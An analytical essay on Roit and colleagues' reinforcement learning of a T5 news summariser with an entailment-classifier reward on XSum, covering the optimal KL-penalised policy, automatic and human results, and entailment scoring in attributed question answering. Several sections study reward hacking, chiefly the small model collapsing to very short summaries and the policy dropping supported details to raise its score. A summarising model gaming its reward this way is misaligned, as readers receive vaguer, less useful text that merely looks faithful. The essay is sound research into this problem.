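The summariser summarised articles from XSum, a collection of about 200,000 BBC news articles. The first sentence of each article serves as the reference summary, and the rest serves as the source. Opening sentences often contain details that the rest of the article doesn't repeat, so a model that learns to imitate them also learns to add unsupported details. Roit and colleagues chose XSum to see whether an entailment reward could correct this problem.

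T5 was first trained to imitate the reference summaries. The resulting model was both the starting point for the policy and the frozen copy for the KL penalty. The reward came from the ANLI classifier introduced in *TRUE*, with the whole article as the premise and the summary as the hypothesis.

This classifier takes a complete summary as input, so the policy receives no entailment reward until it writes the end-of-summary marker. It then receives $r_{\text{NLI}} = \log p(y)$, where $p(y)$ is the classifier's probability that the article entails the summary $y$. A probability of 1 gives a reward of 0, 0.9 gives −0.11, 0.5 gives −0.69 and 0.01 gives −4.61.

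The KL term applies to every token. If $\pi_0$ stands for the frozen copy's probabilities and $\pi$ for the policy's, the term for the $n$-th token is

$$r_{\text{KL}} = \log\frac{\pi_0(y_n)}{\pi(y_n)}$$

where both probabilities depend on the article and on the tokens written so far. The term is negative when the policy gives the token a higher probability than the frozen copy does. A weight $\alpha$ sets the balance between the two parts:

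$$r = (1-\alpha)\,r_{\text{NLI}} + \alpha\,r_{\text{KL}}$$

Training repeats the usual cycle of writing, scoring and updating. The entailment reward arrives only at the end of a summary, so each update needs an estimate of how earlier words affected it. A second network, the value network, learns to use an unfinished summary to predict the reward still to come. If the predicted reward rises after a word, the update makes that word more likely in similar contexts.

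Roit and colleagues report two main versions, one with $\alpha = 0.1$ and a sampling temperature of 1, and the other with $\alpha = 0.2$ and a temperature of 0.3. A lower temperature makes the policy choose its most likely words more often. Because the versions differ in both settings, comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of $\alpha$.

### The ideal end point

The best possible policy for this reward has a simple formula. The log ratios for the individual tokens add up to the log ratio for the whole summary, so a policy's average total reward on an article is

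$$\sum_y \pi(y)\left[(1-\alpha)\log p(y) + \alpha\log\frac{\pi_0(y)}{\pi(y)}\right]$$

Dividing by $\alpha$ doesn't change which policy is best. With $k = (1-\alpha)/\alpha$, the expression becomes

$$\sum_y \pi(y)\log\frac{\pi_0(y)\,p(y)^k}{\pi(y)}$$

Let $Z$ be the sum of $\pi_0(y)\,p(y)^k$ over all possible summaries. The last expression then equals $\log Z$ minus the KL divergence between $\pi$ and the distribution $\pi_0(y)\,p(y)^k/Z$. The policy can't affect $Z$, and a KL divergence is never below zero, so the best policy is the one that makes the divergence zero:

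$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_0(y)\,p(y)^{(1-\alpha)/\alpha}$$

This is a special case of a result derived for any reward $r$ in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022). In the general result, the starting model's probability is multiplied by $\exp(r/\beta)$, where $\beta$ is the weight of the penalty. Here the reward is the logarithm of the entailment probability, so this factor is a power of that probability. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) proves the general result in a few lines with a Lagrange multiplier.

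The power is 9 when $\alpha$ is 0.1 and 4 when $\alpha$ is 0.2. Suppose the starting model is equally likely to write two summaries, which the classifier scores at 0.6 and 0.9. The second score is 1.5 times the first, so the ideal policy would favour the second summary by $1.5^9$, or about 38 to 1, when $\alpha$ is 0.1, and by $1.5^4$, or about 5 to 1, when $\alpha$ is 0.2. Without a KL penalty, the ideal policy would write only the summary with the highest score, however unlikely the starting model was to write it.

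A power of 9 makes the entailment score a very strict filter. The ideal distribution is the one you would get by drawing summaries from the starting model and keeping only those that pass nine independent checks, where the chance of passing each check equals the entailment score. A summary that scores 0.9 passes all nine checks 39% of the time, and one that scores 0.6 passes them all 1% of the time.

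The reward is almost flat near a probability of 1. Under the ideal policy with $\alpha = 0.1$, raising a score from 0.95 to 0.99 makes a summary only 1.4 times as likely, and raising it further can add at most 9% to that likelihood. Raising a score from 0.1 to 0.5 makes a summary almost two million times as likely. A classifier's slight preference among well-supported summaries therefore has little effect compared with a flaw that lifts an unsupported summary from a low score to a high one.

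In practice, training falls well short of this ideal. The policy learns only from summaries it writes, so it may miss well-supported summaries that the starting model would almost never produce. It also has to handle all articles with one set of parameters, and Korbak and colleagues point out that perhaps no model of this kind can represent the ideal distribution exactly. Training lasted 20,000 steps, and only the value network learned during the first 5,000.

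The results are consistent with this. At $\alpha = 0.2$, the ideal policy would favour a summary scoring 0.9 over an equally likely one scoring 0.1 by more than 6,500 to 1. Yet 17% of the summaries from that version scored below 0.5. The starting model may have given every high-scoring summary a low probability for some articles, but this would have to be true of many articles to explain the whole shortfall.

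### Automatic results on XSum

The table compares the largest models, which have 11 billion parameters. The "Filtered" model learned to imitate only the 60% of reference summaries that the classifier accepted. The "Labelled" model learned to imitate all of them, with a phrase before each article stating whether the classifier had accepted its reference summary. Coverage is the percentage of a summary's words that also occur in the article, and density roughly measures the length of the copied runs of words.

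| Summariser | Entailed (%) | Q² | ROUGE-1 | Coverage (%) | Density | Length (words) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 63.9 | 41.1 | 45.3 | 68.9 | 0.79 | 21.7 |
| Filtered | 74.5 | 43.0 | 43.8 | 69.2 | 0.81 | 20.7 |
| Labelled | 71.6 | 43.3 | 45.2 | 69.8 | 0.82 | 20.9 |
| Entailment reward, $\alpha = 0.2$ | 83.2 | 48.4 | 44.8 | 72.1 | 0.91 | 20.1 |
| Entailment reward, $\alpha = 0.1$ | 94.7 | 54.8 | 41.8 | 75.0 | 0.98 | 17.7 |

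The first column shows how well the policy learned to satisfy its own reward, so it can't show that the summaries became more faithful. Q² is a more independent check. It generates questions from the summary, answers them from the article and compares the two sets of answers. Its rise from 41.1 to 54.8 suggests that much of the improvement is real, and human raters also found these summaries better supported. But a vaguer summary contains fewer details for Q² to check, so omitting details would also raise the score.

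The fall in ROUGE-1 may mean that the summaries lost important content. It may also mean that they lost unsupported details. Many XSum reference summaries contain such details, and repeating them raises a summary's ROUGE score.

Coverage rose by six percentage points, and the lengths suggest that this happened because the summaries became shorter, rather than because the policy was exploiting a preference for shared words. Multiplying average length by average coverage gives a rough count of 15.0 words per summary that occur in the article and 6.7 that don't. After training with $\alpha = 0.1$, the counts are 13.3 and 4.4. The summaries lost words of both kinds, but coverage rose because they lost words that aren't in the article faster.

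Density also stayed low, at 0.98, compared with 1.21 for CLIFF and 1.42 for FactPegasus, two earlier systems designed for faithful summaries. When Roit and colleagues varied the temperature, policies with lower temperatures used more of the article's words at every value of $\alpha$ but had lower entailment scores. If word overlap had been the main way to raise the reward, the two measures should have risen together.

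On TL;DR, a collection of Reddit posts with short summaries, training changed much less. The classifier accepted 94.1% of the starting model's summaries, and training raised this to 99.4% while the average length fell only from 27.7 words to 26.6. A reward that flattens near 1 should produce small changes here, since most summaries had little left to gain. An existing summariser trained on people's preferences between summaries averaged 37.1 words on the same posts, and the classifier accepted 94.6% of its summaries. Training on human preferences therefore pushed length in the opposite direction, although people may overvalue long summaries.

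### The small model

Roit and colleagues repeated the training with T5 models of 220 million, 770 million and 11 billion parameters. The entailment rate rose for all three. The two larger models changed the length of their summaries only slightly, but the smallest began to write summaries half as long as the references, which Roit and colleagues call hacking the reward.

All three learned from the same classifier, so a bias in the classifier can't by itself explain why only one collapsed. Roit and colleagues suggest two reasons. First, a larger policy may be better able to satisfy the reward and the KL penalty at once. Second, the frozen copy is the same size as the policy, and a larger copy may give lower probabilities to uninformative summaries, increasing the penalty for writing them. The small model's training was unstable, so they used a temperature of 0.3 for its entry in their main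 results, where its summaries averaged 17.7 words.

Pasunuru and Bansal (2018), in *Multi-Reward Reinforced Summarization with Saliency and Entailment*, trained a news summariser partly on the scores of a classifier trained on SNLI and MNLI. They used the reference summary as the premise because the full article worked less well. They also multiplied the entailment score by the length of the generated summary divided by that of the reference, to stop very short sentences from getting "misleadingly high" scores. A summary a quarter as long as its reference could therefore receive at most a quarter of the full reward.

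This correction works whether the high scores come from an artefact or from logic, so Pasunuru and Bansal did not need to find out which. One drawback is that it rewards a summary for being longer than the reference. It also requires a reference summary, which Roit and colleagues wanted to avoid.

### Sixty summaries whose verdict changed

To see what the policy was learning, Roit and colleagues collected the summaries that the version with $\alpha = 0.2$ wrote for 200 articles at intervals of 4,000 training steps. They then picked 60 cases where the classifier's label changed between consecutive checkpoints. Most labels changed only once, from not entailed to entailed. The main clause and its participants usually stayed the same, so Roit and colleagues could sort the changes by hand.

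| Change | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Detail omitted | 27 | Two people arrested "on suspicion of manslaughter" become two people arrested |
| Claim changed | 16 | An official who said that Boko Haram was no longer a threat now denies that it attacked a mosque |
| Broader wording | 13 | Astronauts who "landed in Florida" now "returned to Earth" |
| Detail replaced | 8 | A football manager's companion changes from one named player to another |

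(Some summaries changed in more than one way, so the counts add up to more than 60. In the football example, the verdict went from entailed to not entailed.)

The omissions and the broader wordings resemble the shortcuts that Gururangan and colleagues found in entailed hypotheses. Replacing "landed in Florida" with "returned to Earth" is much like replacing "beach" with "outdoors".

The match is weaker in other respects. The omitted details were typically places and times, whereas the strongest signs of a neutral hypothesis in SNLI and MNLI include reasons, purposes and superlatives. The 16 changed claims don't match the profile at all. The new Boko Haram summary is about as long as the old one and just as detailed, and it contains a denial.

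Two of the published examples are also less clear than their labels suggest. The summary that lost "on suspicion of manslaughter" also changed a dead boy's age from three to four, and the classifier may have been reacting to that change. Another summary replaces the claim that Afghan forces "repelled an advance" by the Taliban with the broader claim that they "have been battling" the group. But it also drops "officials say", which makes the claim stronger. A classifier with the lexical overlap heuristic would fail to penalise this kind of omission, although the article may have supported the claim without the attribution.

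More generally, Roit and colleagues looked only at changes that came with a new verdict, so their sample doesn't show how often the policy omitted details when the verdict stayed the same. If omissions were just as common there, the 27 cases would be weak evidence of what changed the classifier's verdict. Another limit is that the analysis covers the milder version, whose summaries were on average only 1.5 words shorter than the starting model's, compared with four words shorter for the version with $\alpha = 0.1$.

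### Whether ANLI contains the same artefacts

The profile comes from SNLI and MNLI, but the reward classifier was trained on ANLI. Nie and colleagues trained RoBERTa on ANLI's hypotheses without their premises. It scored 51.0%, 42.6% and 41.5% on the test sets from the three rounds, where guessing would score 33%, so a hypothesis's wording still helps predict its label. The same model scored 51.9% on MNLI, so some of the cues in ANLI's training data also predict labels in MNLI.

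A hypothesis-only model trained on SNLI and MNLI did no better than chance on ANLI's test sets, probably because those sets contain only hypotheses that had fooled a model. Most of ANLI's training pairs had not fooled one, so its training data can contain familiar cues that the test sets lack.

Length doesn't seem to be one of these cues. *ANLIzing the Adversarial Natural Language Inference Dataset* (Williams, Thrush and Kiela, 2020) gives the average lengths of the hypotheses.

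| Label | SNLI (words) | ANLI (words) |
|---|---|---|
| Entailment | 6.8 | 10.3 |
| Neutral | 8.3 | 9.4 |
| Contradiction | 7.4 | 11.4 |

Neutral hypotheses are the shortest in ANLI, unlike in SNLI, so a classifier that learned a simple length cue from ANLI would tend to give very short summaries a lower entailment score. A length artefact in the reward's training data is therefore unlikely to explain why the XSum summaries became shorter.

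The same study has limited evidence on numbers, which were also rarer in summaries from the models that Eisenstein and colleagues trained with ANLI classifiers. An expert marked every pair in ANLI's development sets whose label depended on reasoning about numbers. About 37% of these pairs are entailments, slightly more than the third that an even split would give. On this evidence, training on ANLI would not teach a classifier to treat numbers as a sign that a summary is unsupported. However, the development sets contain only verified model errors, and the much larger training set could have a different balance.

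### Why fewer details are easier to support

The rival explanation needs no artefact. Suppose a detailed summary $S$ consists of a general claim $G$ and an extra detail $d$. Whenever $S$ is true, $G$ is true as well, so any article that entails $S$ also entails $G$. For a classifier whose probabilities are consistent,

$$p(S) = p(G)\times p(d \mid G)$$

where the last term is the probability that the article supports the detail, given that it supports the general claim. This term can't exceed 1, so $G$ must score at least as high as $S$. If astronauts landed in Florida, they certainly returned to Earth, and the second statement would also be true if they had landed in Kazakhstan.

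Training the policy then magnifies the difference. If the starting model is equally likely to include or omit the detail, and the classifier gives it a 70% probability of being supported, the ideal policy with $\alpha = 0.1$ is $1/0.7^9$, or about 25, times as likely to omit the detail as to include it. With $\alpha = 0.2$, it is about 4 times as likely. Even if the classifier's probability is 95%, the ideal policy with $\alpha = 0.1$ is 1.6 times as likely to omit the detail. These ratios assume that the classifier's probabilities are perfectly calibrated, so that 95% of the details rated at 95% are supported.

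The starting model had learned to add details that its sources lack. A policy that can't distinguish its wrong details from its correct ones can get a higher reward by leaving out the kinds that are often wrong. Roit and colleagues attribute the shorter summaries to this, writing that the policy learned to mention fewer details to avoid inconsistencies. Names, places and times are easy to get wrong, so this explanation also predicts that they will disappear first.

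It also accounts for the broader wordings, since "battling" covers more situations than "repelled an advance", and for some of the changed claims, since replacing a false claim with a true one rightly raises the score. It doesn't justify the loss of details that the article supports and readers want, which the reward does nothing to prevent.

A classifier could reward general claims both because they are safer and because its training data overstate the connection between generality and entailment. The examples that Roit and colleagues published can't separate these two causes, because the artefact and the logic favour the same change in almost all of them.

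### Observations that would separate them

The two explanations make different predictions for sentences where leaving out a detail makes the claim stronger. If an article reports that all flights to Florida were cancelled, it doesn't follow that all flights were cancelled, though the reverse does follow. Linguists call the position of "flights" here downward entailing, because a statement about a broad group implies the same statement about a narrower one. Words such as "no", "every" and "if" also create such positions.

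Crowdsourced NLI data rarely contain such inferences. According to *HELP* (2019), SNLI and MNLI include many cases where a hypothesis follows because it drops a detail, such as changes in "personal values" becoming changes in "values", but few where a more specific statement follows from a general one. In *Can neural networks understand monotonicity reasoning?* (2019), every model trained on these two datasets did worse on downward inferences than on ordinary ones. *Supporting Context Monotonicity Abstractions in Neural NLI Models* (2021) describes the errors as systematic. Models trained on datasets such as MNLI tend to treat dropping a detail as safe in every sentence, so they confidently give the wrong label when it isn't.

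This gap in the data became a bias in the classifier that a summariser could exploit. None of these three studies tested the classifier that Roit and colleagues used. A researcher could give it pairs of summaries with and without "to Florida" and check whether the shorter one loses its high score, then count such omissions in the summaries before and after training. If the change comes from logic, the policy should drop details from ordinary sentences but keep the ones that limit an "all" or a "no", whereas an inherited bias should make it drop both kinds.

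Researchers could also have human raters mark each detail in the starting model's summaries as supported or unsupported by the article, then see which details training removes. If the classifier is accurate, the policy should lose mainly unsupported details, along with supported ones of the kinds that the starting model often gets wrong. The artefact profile predicts that supported reasons and negations will disappear faster than other kinds of supported detail that the starting model gets right equally often, and researchers could use the same marks to test this.

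The most direct experiment would repeat the summariser's training with a different classifier and keep everything else the same. The new classifier would be as accurate as the first, but trained on data in which general hypotheses are no more likely to be entailed than specific ones. If the new summaries were just as short and general, the artefact would have contributed little. If they kept more supported details, the difference would measure how much the artefact had affected the summariser. One training run of the largest model took Roit and colleagues about 17 hours on 64 of Google's TPU chips, and they did 24 such runs just to choose their settings.

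## Where human raters and the entailment reward disagreed

The classifier accepted 95% of the summaries that the summariser wrote after training with the weaker KL penalty ($\alpha = 0.1$), but human raters found only 57% of them fully supported by the article. Roit and colleagues cite this kind of gap as evidence that the classifier's biases passed into the summaries. But the model they started from, which had not yet been trained on the classifier's scores, shows a gap of almost the same size.

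### How people rated the summaries

Roit and colleagues took 100 examples from XSum's test set and had three people rate each summary. The raters came from a pool of eleven native English speakers who had read two pages of instructions and completed a training round of ten examples. They answered yes or no to four questions: whether the summary was understandable, whether the article supported all of it, whether it captured the article's main idea and whether it was concise. They had to answer no for even a slight deviation. To judge support, they applied the "according to the article" test from Rashkin and colleagues and marked the phrase that made a summary fail.

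For 60% of the summaries, all three raters agreed on whether the article supported the summary. If they had answered at random with the same overall share of yes answers (about 35%), they would have agreed about 32% of the time. The raters clearly shared a standard but often applied it differently. The guidelines may be partly to blame. They first require everything in the summary to appear in the article, but then say to answer no if "key details" are unsupported, which leaves it unclear how to judge a summary whose only unsupported details are minor.

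The table compares the classifier's verdicts with the raters'. If the classifier accepts a share $A$ of the summaries and the raters accept a share $H$, then both accept at most a share $H$. Raters would therefore reject at least $(A-H)/A$ of the summaries that the classifier accepts. The last column gives this minimum.

| Summariser | Classifier accepts (%) | Raters accept (%) | Gap (points) | Accepted summaries that raters would reject |
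|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 63.9 | 27.3 | 37 | at least 57% |
| Filtered | 74.5 | 31.3 | 43 | at least 58% |
| CLIFF | 68.2 | 28.3 | 40 | at least 58% |
| Entailment reward, $\alpha = 0.2$ | 83.2 | 39.0 | 44 | at least 53% |
| Entailment reward, $\alpha = 0.1$ | 94.7 | 56.6 | 38 | at least 40% |

The classifier judged the whole test set, while the raters judged only 100 examples. The published margin of error for the 56.6% is ±5.6 points, but it treats the 300 ratings as independent. Because three people rated each summary, the real margin is wider, at up to about 10 points. Chance cannot explain gaps of this size, but the differences between them are too small to interpret.

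The raters' figures are also shares of individual ratings. By majority vote, 61 of the 100 summaries from the $\alpha = 0.1$ version were supported, which reduces its gap to 34 points.

Part of the gap depends on the classifier's cut-off. Roit and colleagues counted a summary as accepted if its entailment probability was above 0.5, and a stricter cut-off would shrink the gap without changing which summaries the classifier prefers. *TRUE* tested the same classifier without a cut-off on 2,500 XSum summaries, only 10.2% of which people had judged consistent. The classifier scored the consistent summary higher than the inconsistent one in 77.9% of comparisons, the best result of any single measure on that collection. A classifier can therefore accept far too many summaries and still give a generator useful feedback.

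### The gap before training

The imitation-only model and CLIFF were trained without the classifier. Their gaps are 37 and 40 points, compared with 38 for the version trained with the weaker penalty.

The reference summaries show a similar gap. The classifier accepted 60% of those in the training set, while the raters accepted 23.6% of their sample from the test set. BBC journalists wrote these summaries, so no NLI dataset can have influenced them.

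When the classifier's scores and the raters' judgements differ on human-written XSum summaries, either the classifier's criteria differ from the raters' or at least one of them is often wrong. This difference cannot show that a generator has inherited a bias, because no generator wrote the summaries. The classifier may still accept more summaries than the raters do because of its training data, but showing that would require evidence about the classifier and ANLI rather than about the summariser.

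If training had mainly taught the summariser to exploit the classifier, the classifier's acceptance rate should have risen much more than the raters'. With the stronger penalty, the classifier's rate rose by 19 points and the raters' by 12. With the weaker penalty, they rose by 31 and 29 points. The gap between the gains narrowed as the penalty weakened, whereas reward gaming would usually widen it.

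The reference summaries also help explain why filtering worked less well. Even if the classifier kept every reference that raters would call supported, those would make up 39% of the references it kept (23.6 out of 60). The "Filtered" model therefore still learned mostly from unsupported summaries, and its human rating was only four points above the imitation-only model's.

### Errors that training removed and errors that it left

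The number of false acceptances could change during training even if the gap stays similar, because the classifier may also reject some summaries that raters accept. The possible range is fairly narrow, though. Out of every 100 summaries, the number of false acceptances must be at least $A - H$ and can't exceed $A$, the number the classifier accepts, or $100 - H$, the number raters reject.

This gives between 37 and 64 false acceptances per 100 summaries for the starting model, and between 38 and 43 for the version with the weaker penalty. If we ignore sampling error, training added at most 7 per 100 and may have removed as many as 26.

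The number of summaries the classifier rejected fell much more, from 36 per 100 to 5. The simplest reading is that training replaced most of the detectable errors with supported text and left roughly as many undetected errors as before. This fits Roit and colleagues' statement that their method cannot correct errors the reward does not detect.

Of the unsupported summaries, the classifier accepted at least 50% of those from the starting model and at least 88% of those written after training with the weaker penalty. The same rise would occur if training only removed errors the classifier could detect, so it does not establish that the summariser learned to produce errors that the classifier misses.

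These totals do not rule out inheritance entirely. Training could have removed some old false acceptances and introduced new ones that follow patterns in ANLI. To check this, researchers would need to sort the unsupported summaries by type of error before and after training. Roit and colleagues sorted only those from the version with the weaker penalty.

### Main ideas and conciseness

The raters' answers about main ideas and conciseness also improved, although the entailment reward measures neither. The table gives the percentage of yes answers.

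| Summaries | Understandable | Supported | Main idea | Concise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XSum references | 99.3 | 23.6 | 62.6 | 30.3 |
| Imitation only | 99.0 | 27.3 | 61.6 | 35.0 |
| Entailment reward, $\alpha = 0.2$ | 98.0 | 39.0 | 70.6 | 45.3 |
| Entailment reward, $\alpha = 0.1$ | 98.7 | 56.6 | 78.0 | 61.0 |

The rise in the main-idea score is good evidence that the summaries did not become so vague that they lost the main idea. A summary like "Some people voted on a library" would be fully supported but would fail the main-idea question because it leaves out the closure. The rise also adds information beyond the improvement in support, because under the guidelines a summary can pass on its main idea even if some details are wrong.

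The conciseness score is weaker evidence of quality. Raters answered no if a summary contained any detail that was not central to the article, so a summariser that dropped details for any reason would tend to score higher. None of the four questions covered whether a summary had left out a supported detail that a reader would want. If training removed secondary reasons or places that the article gives, these ratings would improve or stay the same.

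### The ambassador and other added details

Roit and colleagues examined the 39 summaries from the $\alpha = 0.1$ version that most raters had found unsupported. In 28 of them, the error was a local addition, usually a name, number, place or role that the article did not mention. Another 5 contradicted the article, and 5 contained major inventions. (These categories add up to 38.)

One article mentioned Kevin O'Malley without giving his job, and the summary called him the Irish ambassador. Roit and colleagues say the title is correct but still count it as an error, because the article does not give it.

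The classifier accepted most of these summaries. Roit and colleagues suggest that it may have relied on background knowledge instead of the article. The underlying model was trained on large amounts of text before its NLI training, and that text could have included information about O'Malley.

The classifier's background knowledge could explain why it accepted the ambassador's title, but Roit and colleagues do not report how many of the 28 additions were true. Such knowledge would not directly explain why the classifier accepted an invented number or the wrong town.

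Another possible reason is that one wrong detail has little effect on the score when the rest of the summary is right. *TRUE* found that even its best measures missed such subtle errors. In one example, police had questioned a French politician and his wife over claims that she was paid for fake work. The generated text changed this to claims that she had "worked illegally". This explanation covers false additions as well as true ones. It would also fit a classifier that relies on word overlap, since most words in such a summary still match the article.

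Researchers could separate the two explanations by scoring three versions of each summary: one without the added detail, one with a true detail and one with a false detail of the same length. If the classifier used background knowledge, it should accept the true detail much more often than the false one. If one wrong detail had little effect on the score, the classifier should accept both. Researchers could also replace O'Malley's name with an unknown one in both the article and the summary, so that the classifier could no longer infer his job from his name.

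### Accepting a claim because it is true

Later research supports the idea that models use background knowledge when judging entailment, though mainly for language models that answer from a prompt. In *Sources of Hallucination by Large Language Models on Inference Tasks*, McKenna, Li and colleagues (2023) started with pairs such as the premise "George Bush was the Governor of Texas" and the hypothesis "George Bush is a politician from Texas". They replaced the relation in the premise with a random one, giving "George Bush resided in Texas". The hypothesis then usually no longer followed, though in a manual check about 10% of the new pairs were still entailments.

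McKenna and colleagues also asked each model whether the hypothesis was true, without showing it the premise. When a model labelled the hypothesis true, it was about twice as likely to wrongly label the altered pair as entailment (1.9 times for LLaMA-65B, 2.2 for GPT-3.5 and 2.0 for PaLM-540B). They call this an attestation bias. Telling the models to ignore information from their training made little difference.

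Names seem to trigger the recall. In another test, McKenna and colleagues replaced the names in both sentences with other names of the same type, which left the correct label unchanged. GPT-3.5 recognised 92% of the entailments with the original names, 67% with rare replacements and 55% with common ones.

McKenna and colleagues trace the bias to pretraining, since LLaMA and PaLM had received no other training. If the classifier that Roit and colleagues used has the same bias, at least part of it probably comes from T5's pretraining text. That part would still bias the reward and could affect the summaries, but it would not be an artefact of how annotators wrote ANLI. Whether the classifier has this bias is uncertain, because McKenna and colleagues prompted their models with four examples and did not fine-tune them. They only speculate that classifiers trained on NLI data might behave the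 same way.

Their study also found a bias relevant to vague summaries. With the names masked, the three models were 1.6 to 2.0 times as likely to wrongly accept a hypothesis if its main verb phrase was more common than the premise's. This shortcut often gives the right answer because more common words tend to be more general, as "run" is more general than "sprint". A classifier could therefore favour general wording because of its pretraining, even if its NLI data contained no such pattern.

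*Explicit Inductive Inference using Large Language Models* (2024) argues that attestation bias is harmless when the model already considers the premise true. On this argument, a hypothesis that follows from a true premise tends to be true as well, so the truth of the hypothesis is a good guide to the label. This may work for pairs of short statements about the same people or things, but it would not help a rater of summaries, because an accurate article about O'Malley still does not support a job title it never mentions.

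Models that judge other models' output can show a similar weakness. *Judging Against the Reference* (2026) gave language models a reference answer to mark other answers against. The models often failed to follow the reference when it conflicted with what they had learned in training, but marked almost normally when a substituted reference agreed with it.

Kochelka, Papáček and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Make More Mistakes If They Do Not Believe the Input Data?*, found a milder effect. They had language models turn lists of facts into sentences, then compared a judge model's faithfulness scores with human ones. On a scale from 1 to 5, the judge's scores were 0.35 points higher than the human ones when the facts were true, and 0.16 points higher when the researchers had altered them to be false. But the judge could not reliably tell true facts from altered ones when asked, so belief in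 the true facts may not explain the difference.

The generators in that study appeared three to four times as sensitive to false facts under a second judge as under the first, on the same sentences. Kochelka and colleagues warn that researchers can easily mistake a judge's bias for a property of the generator. Roit and colleagues run the same risk in their inference from the gap.

### Strict raters, broad labels and classifier errors

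The raters' strictness explains some of the gap, but they were probably not unusually strict. Roit and colleagues' raters found that articles supported 23.6% of XSum's reference summaries, close to the figure of about 20% that the paper cites from earlier work by Maynez and colleagues. Rating mistakes could also explain some of the gap. The *TRUE* team checked 100 random examples from its collections and found wrong human labels in 10. If Roit and colleagues' raters erred as often, and always by rejecting supported summaries, their mistakes would account for about 10 of the 38 points.

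It is at least as plausible that human raters mistakenly called unfaithful summaries faithful. In *Averaging Bias*, Zhang, Feng and Zhou (2026) tested whether human labels on four summarisation benchmarks follow the rule that one unsupported sentence makes a whole summary unfaithful. They had five language models score each sentence, then compared the human label with the lowest sentence score and with the average. The average matched the human labels better for all five models on two of the benchmarks, and for three of the five on the other two. When all five models flagged a sentence in a summary that people called faithful, a manual check confirmed the error in 50% to 89% of cases, depending on the benchmark.

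XSum summaries are usually a single sentence, so raters can't average over several sentences. But Zhang, Feng and Zhou found that raters also tend to average over separate claims within a sentence. Roit and colleagues asked raters to answer no at any slight deviation, which should reduce this tendency. The gap would be smaller if the same classifier judgements were compared with more lenient labels.

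The ambassador's title is an error under some definitions of support but not others. *FaithBench* (2024), a collection of summaries with marked errors, has a separate "benign" label for such cases. *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* (2025) explains that this label covers information that is missing from the article but supported by world knowledge. *FaithBench* reports low agreement between annotators on these intermediate cases.

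Even strict raters need some background knowledge. In an example from Rashkin and colleagues, a source gives the running times of three films, and the text gives the total for the "Lord of the Rings" trilogy. To accept the total, a rater has to know that these three films make up the trilogy. Unlike in the case of the ambassador's title, this knowledge connects facts in the source rather than supplying a missing one, but the two uses can be hard to tell apart.

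Differences in the definition of support could explain at most the 28 local additions, and only if all of them were true. The ten contradictions and major inventions are errors under any definition. The classifier rejects only about 5 in 100 summaries from this version, so if the rated sample was typical, it must have accepted at least about half of those ten, even if it rejected nothing else. The reward therefore reflects classifier errors as well as differences of definition.

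The length of the articles may explain some of these errors. *TRUE* found that its best measures became less accurate when the source was longer than about 200 words, though the classifier still performed fairly well on sources of more than 500 words. ANLI gave it little training on long texts, since the Wikipedia passages in the first round had only 250 to 600 characters.

Errors of this kind also appear in more recent applications. *Faithful by Design* (2026) compared three NLI measures with human ratings of faithfulness for 51 summaries of clinical trials. The best measure had a rank correlation of only 0.30 with the human ratings. According to the paper, a sentence about how a drug works may score highly even if the trial record never mentions it. Such a sentence is neutral under the NLI definitions, so a high score would be a classifier error.

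ANLI may have contributed by teaching the classifier to use outside knowledge. Its writers had to produce entailments that were "definitely correct" given the passage, and Nie and colleagues found that 58% of the development examples they analysed required reasoning or facts from outside the passage. According to Williams and colleagues, entailments that need such reasoning or facts make up 15% to 19% of all examples in the development sets, or about half of the entailments if the three labels are equally common. Some depend on common facts, such as that "the land of koalas and kangaroos" is Australia.

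But ANLI also contains examples that should discourage unsupported additions. One passage describes an Indian politician whose brother was a novelist, and the hypothesis adds that the brother was also a politician. The correct label is neutral, because the passage does not say whether he was. Outside knowledge or reasoning is more common among neutral examples, at 30% to 31% of the development sets, so the need for it does not by itself indicate entailment.

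If ANLI did make the classifier more willing to accept the ambassador's title, the cause would be how the dataset defines entailment. The training data would then have affected the reward, but not through an annotation artefact, because the labels would still reflect a relation between the two texts that people recognise using background knowledge.

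## Entailment scores in question answering with sources

Bohnet and colleagues compared an entailment score with human attribution judgements on 1,000 questions that people had typed into Google. Each question-answering system had to return a short answer and a Wikipedia paragraph supporting it. Five raters judged each answer by the two yes-or-no questions from Rashkin and colleagues, and the majority decided. The entailment score is called AutoAIS, where AIS stands for "attributable to identified sources". The mixture classifier takes the paragraph as the premise and the question with its answer as the hypothesis, and the answer counts as attributable if the probability of entailment is at least 0.5.

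Across systems, AutoAIS scores correlated with the human ratings at 0.96, compared with only 0.45 for exact match, which checks whether an answer is identical to a reference answer. One reason is that many questions have several good answers. When asked where the tea in the Boston Tea Party came from, one system answered "China" and cited a paragraph about tea from China, but the reference answers were England and the East India Company.

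On single questions, the correlation between AutoAIS and the raters was "much lower" and more variable. Bohnet and colleagues give no figure, but they warn against reading individual scores too closely.

### Errors that cancel in an average

A score can be accurate for a whole system but unreliable for single answers because opposite errors cancel. Suppose raters accept 200 of 1,000 passages, and the classifier wrongly rejects 40 of those 200 and wrongly accepts 40 of the other 800. The classifier still accepts 200 passages in total, so its average matches the raters'.

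Now suppose a developer shows users only the 200 passages that the classifier accepts. The classifier counts all of them as supported, but the raters count only 160, or 80%. Filtering keeps the 40 false acceptances and removes the 40 false rejections that had offset them.

Selection still helps a lot in this example, since only 20% of passages chosen at random would be supported. But the classifier can no longer measure how much it helps.

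### Letting the score choose the passage

Bohnet and colleagues tried this with two of their systems. They retrieved fifty passages for each question and presented the one with the highest AutoAIS score. The table gives percentages for their main systems.

| System | Exact match | AutoAIS | Raters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrieves passages, then answers | 41.1 | 66.3 | 65.5 |
| Same, with the passage chosen by AutoAIS | 53.3 | – | 71.4 |
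| Answers, then retrieves a passage | 49.5 | 53.9 | 55.6 |
| Same, with the passage chosen by AutoAIS | 49.5 | – | 59.0 |
| Low-resource: answers, then retrieves by word matching | 39.5 | 41.9 | 48.6 |
| Language model names a web page as its source | 50.1 | 41.5 | 46.0 |

Human ratings rose in both cases, but by less than expected from the AutoAIS scores. Bohnet and colleagues fitted a line relating the two measures across systems, and both reranked versions fell below it. They explain that AutoAIS is noisier on single questions than on whole systems, so raters don't always prefer the passage with the highest score.

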